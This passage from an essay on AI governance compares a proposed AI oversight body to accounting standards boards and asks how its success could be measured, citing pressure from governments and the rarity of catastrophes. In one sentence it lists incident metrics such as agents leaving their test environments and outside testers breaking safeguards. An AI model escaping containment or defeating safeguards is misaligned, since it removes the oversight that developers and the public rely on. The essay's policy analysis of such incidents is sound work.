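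But the accounting board's independence has limits. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments pressed it to let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses. The board agreed within days and skipped its usual public consultation. An AI board might face similar pressure from a government that wanted a new model for its army, or from developers that all wanted to release before Christmas.

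Accounting standards also depend on governments to make companies use them and to punish false accounts. Gadinis's board could announce that a developer had failed an audit, but it could not take the model off the market. His plan is therefore more convincing as a way to write tests than as a way to stop a release. A president could still undermine the system by ignoring the audits, though rewriting the standards would be harder.

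### How would anyone know whether it was working?

A period without a catastrophe after an AI body opened would be only weak evidence that it worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent a year without the body and 2.5 per cent with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) without the body and 78 per cent (0.975¹⁰) with it, so ten safe years would be the most likely result in both cases.

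Hoefer suggests that any compulsory AI regime should expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. That would put pressure on the body to show results. But on the same assumptions, the chance of five years with no disaster would be 88 per cent with the body and 77 per cent without it, so legislators who looked only for disasters could easily keep a useless body or close a good one.

They would need to count smaller failures, as nuclear operators count unplanned shutdowns. For AI, these could include agents that leave their test environments, safeguards that outside testers break, and the time a developer takes to repair a weakness. But a careful developer may report more failures because it looks harder for them. King and Lenox raise the same problem with Responsible Care, whose members might have looked dirtier partly because they measured pollution more accurately. The same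 outside testers should therefore examine every developer with the same methods instead of relying on the companies' own counts.

If membership were voluntary at first, researchers could at least compare developers inside the body with those outside it. This comparison would be much weaker than those in the chemical studies, because there are only about a dozen companies and the more careful ones might join first. It would also become impossible once membership was compulsory, so the testers would need to start measuring before the body opened.
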